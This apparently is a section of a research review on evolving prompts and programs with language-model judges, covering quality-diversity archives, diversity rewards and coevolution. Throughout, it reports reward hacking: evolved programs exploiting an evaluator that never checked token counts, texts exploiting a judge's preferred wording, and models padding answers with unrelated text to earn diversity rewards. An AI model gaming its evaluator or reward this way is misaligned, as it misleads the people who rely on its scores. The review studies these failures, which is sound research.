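*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and pass its trick on to the whole population. In its system, Vesper, a second agent inspects every program that passes the evaluation, and any it flags can't become parents. The paper presents takeover as a risk but doesn't measure it. Takeover can happen quickly. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, a single founding line took over eight of the ten populations within 25 rounds.

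An archive could slow the spread of an exploit, which is otherwise fast. Suppose one variant in a population of 100 has an exploit that outscores everything else. If the top half become parents and each leaves two copies, the number of variants with the exploit doubles every generation, and they fill the population after seven generations.

When the 100 variants are in separate cells and each generation makes 100 copies of randomly drawn parents, a copy that lands in its parent's cell can replace only its parent, so the exploit spreads only when a copy of it lands in another cell. If one copy in ten does so, and every other cell is equally likely, the exploit takes about 50 generations to reach half the cells and about 100 to reach them all. If every copy lands in a different cell from its parent, it takes about five generations to reach half and about ten to reach all. The second premise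 therefore holds only when copying rarely changes a variant's type. Rewording can easily turn a prompt for short replies into one for long replies, so an archive sorted by reply length may offer little protection.

Common tools also deliberately move programs between types. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, a tool for evolving programs with a language model. OpenEvolve shows the model a parent together with other programs from across a MAP-Elites archive. It also runs several populations, called islands, and periodically copies high scorers between them. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, likewise sends each island's top programs to its neighbours. These exchanges help good ideas spread, but they would spread exploits in the same way.

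If researchers report only the top scorer, one exploiting program can also spoil the result without taking over the population. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to write programs that decide which tokens a language model should keep in memory. Each program was supposed to keep a fixed number, but the evaluator never counted them. In two of four runs, the evolved program kept every token and scored 95.6, the same as the model with no compression. A later run found another exploit, and the researchers had to discard its highest-scoring program and use an earlier one. Other cells may have contained sound programs in all these runs, but the exploiting programs scored highest.

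### When one model supplies both the scores and the types

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) is an early test of an archive for which the third premise does not hold. Its method, QDAIF, evolved opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. A language model scored each text by how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the text was good or on topic. The same model placed each text in one of 20 cells, for example along a scale from romance to horror. A second model wrote new texts by imitating ones already in the archive.

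Six people, drawn from the paper's authors and their colleagues, then read five texts from each of 28 experiments without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text and gave it a category and a quality rating from 1 to 5.

The judge sorted texts into categories fairly well. It agreed with an individual reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category, the judge agreed with them 82% of the time, and this rose to 95% when that category was not the neutral one.

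The judge's quality scores were less reliable. People generally gave higher ratings to texts with higher scores, but this did not hold among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. According to the paper, some of these texts may have scored well because they used wording that the judge overrated. Selection pushes texts towards this range, so the scores were least informative for the texts most likely to be selected.

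The main comparison gives some support for keeping a population diverse. Its figures are averages over one set of opinions and two sets of stories. The combined score rises when people find good texts in more categories.

| Method | Quality rating from people | Combined quality and variety, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a fixed prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Evolution for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
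| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |

People preferred QDAIF's texts to those from evolution for quality alone, as the argument for diversity predicts. But they rated texts from the fixed prompt, which involved no selection, slightly higher than QDAIF's. By the judge's combined measure, however, QDAIF was significantly better than both alternatives. Each average comes from only 15 texts, so even the gap between the two evolutionary methods is weak evidence.

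The judge and the readers disagreed much more when evolution started without hand-written examples. The judge's total score for the archive fell only slightly, if at all, but the readers' average rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. The paper again describes this as possible reward hacking, with poor texts in cells across the archive. In another test, when a larger model wrote the stories, the readers' average rating rose from 3.43 to 4.03 while the judge's total fell.

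A cruder evaluator did worse still, even with the same kind of archive. It scored each opinion by how closely its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, matched the embedding of a phrase describing the task. The top-scoring texts ended up closely resembling the phrase. In four matched pairs of experiments, people gave these texts average ratings of 1.3 to 2.3, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 for texts scored by the language model.

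An archive maintains variety only in the features its designers choose to measure, and that choice also affected the stories. When the archive sorted them by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

Later work reports similar problems. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers, note that language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look as good as possible. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model decides whether each new entry is novel enough to keep. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but its measured diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations. According to the paper, this is probably because the new entries differed from their neighbours but stayed within the range of ideas the archive already covered.

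Measuring types with a program avoids the judge's labelling errors. *RankEvolve*, for instance, sorts programs by code length and by the number of edits that separate them from the rest of the population. This satisfies the third premise but doesn't guarantee meaningful variety. Adding useless code to a program that contains an exploit makes it longer, so the same exploit could occupy several cells.

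### Rewarding difference for its own sake

MAP-Elites doesn't reward variants for being different, although an empty cell accepts any variant. Other methods do reward difference, and models have earned that reward in many ways without producing anything usefully new. The experiments below use reinforcement learning, but selection on the same rewards would favour the same tricks.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DQO. It samples several responses to the same prompt, turns each into an embedding of length 1 and rewards the group for the volume its embeddings span. For two responses with a cosine similarity of c, the squared volume is 1 − c², which is 0.19 for two similar responses (c = 0.9) and 1 for two unrelated ones (c = 0).

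The researchers first combined this with a reward that depended only on the final answer to school mathematics problems. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that a girl had 110 coins and then began an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text made the responses differ more from one another and couldn't reduce the reward for a correct answer.

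Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model then added text that was only superficially related to the question. For example, after correctly adding up a man's lunch and coffee breaks, it invented a new problem about walking his dog.

The padding did not appear when a reward model scored the whole response, so Chen and colleagues used one in their main experiments. Here a judge was harder to game than an exact check, because the check scored only the answer. The reward model may still have had weaknesses of its own.

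DQO's responses may also have differed more in wording than in substance. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by mathematical approach. Its groupings matched human labels for 85% of 80 sampled pairs. The table shows the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | Three-billion-parameter model | Seven-billion-parameter model |
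|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |

DQO preserved slightly more approaches than ordinary training in the smaller model but fewer in the larger one. Lee and colleagues then rewarded a model directly for producing solutions that a language-model judge rated as diverse. The model learned to exploit that judge's preferences instead of finding new approaches. A judge that measures diversity well can therefore become unreliable once a model is trained to raise its ratings.

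Models have gamed other diversity rewards in other ways. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model rewarded for unusual word sequences often switched languages or commented on the problem's difficulty. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity among all answers, or only among wrong ones, made the responses extremely long and much less accurate. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding diversity only among correct answers largely solved the problem.

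*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a response a diversity reward only if its quality score passes a threshold, and separately penalizes problems with length, language or format. The threshold works like a minimal criterion and should remove gibberish. But if a judge supplies the quality score, a response that fools the judge can also earn the diversity reward.

*RebuttalAgent* (2026) gives some evidence that a diversity reward can reduce gaming. It trained a model to reply to reviewers of academic papers. Without the diversity reward, the model repeated templates that scored well. The reward, a bonus for differing from a fixed set of generic replies, made the model's writing more varied and closer to an expert's. The evidence is sample replies, not a count of how often the templates appeared. The bonus also targeted an exploit the researchers already knew about, so it may not help against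 an unfamiliar one.

### Diversity in coevolving populations

The older research on coevolution gives clearer results because the experimenters could measure performance without a judge. Gomes and colleagues, for example, tried novelty search on their simulated predators and prey. Novelty search scores individuals by how much their behaviour differs from that of their nearest neighbours, including some from earlier generations. The most balanced version gave individuals credit for novelty only if their fitness was above the median.

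| Selection | Best predator | Best prey | Coverage of good predator behaviours | Coverage of good prey behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Novelty only | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Novelty, if fitness is above the median | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Novelty search reduced the narrowing of behaviour but did not produce significantly better champions. Selecting both populations for novelty alone made the best prey much worse, because too much of the search went into ineffective behaviour. Every version drew its opponents from a hall of fame, and the study didn't count cycles, so it provides no evidence on whether novelty search reduces cycling.

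Spatial separation slows the spread of a winning type by making individuals compete only with their neighbours. Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, placed 900 rules and 900 test strings on a 30-by-30 grid. Each rule had to decide whether a 149-digit string contained more zeros or more ones. It faced only the nine strings at its own and adjoining sites, and competed only with the rules there.

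Pagie and Mitchell describe earlier work in which Pagie and Hogeweg used a similar grid and found that constantly mixing the individuals caused cycling. In this task, cycling typically means the strings alternate between mostly zeros and mostly ones, while the rules alternate between always answering "zeros" and always answering "ones". Without mixing, different types survived in different places, the cycling died out, and good general rules could evolve. In some cases, however, spatial separation led instead to a very diverse population of mediocre individuals.

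Arranging populations in space can also help with loss of gradient. Wiegand and Sarma (2004), in *Spatial Embedding and Loss of Gradient in Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied populations that cooperate instead of competing. They attribute loss of gradient there to one population settling before another. Restricting collaboration and selection to nearby individuals helped keep the populations changing in step, even when the problem strongly favoured one of them.

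Cartlidge and Bullock compared fitness sharing, which rewards individuals for beating opponents that few others beat, with reduced virulence, which rewards tests for losing sometimes. They used a game in which a variant has to match a test's ones in some contests and its zeros in others. A variant can specialise in one kind of contest or become a generalist. The table describes a typical run under each condition.

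| | Without fitness sharing | With fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Full virulence | Cycling, with occasional disengagement | A stable mixture of two kinds of specialist |
| Reduced virulence (v = 0.5) | Generalists | Specialists at first, then generalists |

Fitness sharing stopped the cycling but left the population in a mediocre stable state. The two groups of specialists together won about half their contests, but each specialist was very weak in the other kind of contest. A population of prompts could split in the same way, with some handling only refunds and others only repairs, which would be bad for a company that needs one prompt for both. Adding reduced virulence moved the population out of this state because it stopped rewarding tests for being as hard as possible to match.

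Diversity doesn't guarantee a gradient either, because a diverse population can still disengage if every member loses to every opponent. Cartlidge and Bullock report that Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack used fitness sharing on the task with zeros and ones, but still had to limit the difficulty of the tests to prevent disengagement.

### Diverse variants or diverse tests

A diverse population offers a wider choice of variants, but diverse tests can provide more information about each one. Suppose a trick adds two points to a prompt's score on letters about refunds and nothing on other letters. If all the test letters are about refunds, the trick raises the average score by two points, and every type of prompt can benefit from it. If a tenth of the letters are about refunds, it raises the average by 0.2 points.

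Varied letters don't help if the same trick works in all of them, as adding length probably would with a judge that prefers long letters. In that case the company needs judges that make different errors.

In Pagie and Mitchell's experiment, high-quality rules appeared in 86 of 100 runs when the strings evolved, but in only 2 of 100 when each generation received new random strings. Both versions used the grid, so the difference came from the test strings. Many mediocre rules treated a long block of identical digits as a sign that the digit was in the majority. The evolving strings came to contain misleading blocks, so rules that ignored such blocks had an advantage.

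When only the proportion of ones could evolve and the order of the digits was random, the number of successful runs fell to 23. But the best rules from those runs were more accurate, averaging 80% on an independent set of strings instead of 76%. Tests that targeted particular weaknesses made success more likely, but the resulting rules were less general.

Evolving the strings also kept the rules more diverse, since older and simpler rules survived alongside better ones. Pagie and Mitchell could not tell whether this diversity helped the search or was only a side effect of the changing tests.

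### A verdict for each failure

| Failure | Does diversity among variants help? |
|---|---|
| Correlated responses | Possibly, if the archive sorts variants by the trait at risk |
| Judge exploitation | It may delay a takeover, but it doesn't correct the judge |
| Overfitting a test set | There is no good evidence that it does |
| Cycling | Yes, in simple games, through fitness sharing or spatial separation |
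| Loss of gradient | Sometimes, but diversity alone isn't enough |
| Mediocre stable states | It can widen the search, but it can also preserve a mixture of weak specialists |

The first verdict is untested. In the token market, an archive sorted by answer length would have kept some agents that wrote long answers, and these were usually the accurate ones. But designers would have had to know in advance that length mattered.

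An archive could even make overfitting worse. Choosing the best of 10,000 variants reveals at most about 13 bits about the test set. Choosing the best of 100 in each of 100 cells reveals up to 664 bits, all of which can influence the next generation. Diversity can still improve performance on new questions, as fitness sharing appears to have done in M2N2, but that doesn't mean it narrows the gap between selection scores and held-out scores.

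The conclusion about cycling is based on experiments that didn't use language models. The Core War experiment did use one, but it didn't test whether its archive reduced cycling.

### An experiment on judge exploitation

The study of QDAIF came closest to a direct test, because people rated texts from diverse and ordinary populations that had evolved against the same judge. A larger experiment could compare four conditions:

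- ordinary selection of the top half;
- an archive that sorts variants by features a program can measure;
- an archive in which the judge assigns the types;
- random survival, to measure what rewording does without selection.

All four would start from the same prompts and use the same judge, rewording model and number of evaluations. Each would need at least ten runs of perhaps 50 generations, long enough to reveal any delay in takeover.

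The experimenters could also plant a known error by adding a small bonus to the judge's score for any reply that contains an apology. Counting the prompts that produce apologies would show how fast the exploit spreads in each condition. Detecting exploits that nobody had planted would require people to compare early and late replies without knowing which was which or how the judge had scored them.

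The comparison between conditions should use prompts that the judge scored equally. An archive's average elite has less error because selection within cells is weaker, so comparing averages would make diversity look protective even if diversity itself had no effect. If people preferred the archive's prompts to equally high-scoring prompts from the ordinary population, diversity would have reduced exploitation. With 400 human comparisons per condition, a difference of ten percentage points would be nearly three standard errors, although variation between runs would make the result less certain.

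A final stage would test the fourth premise. The original judge would choose one prompt from each archive and one from the ordinary population's 100 top scorers, and then people would choose from the same two groups. If people's picks from the two groups were equally good, the company could skip the archive and spend its money on human graders.
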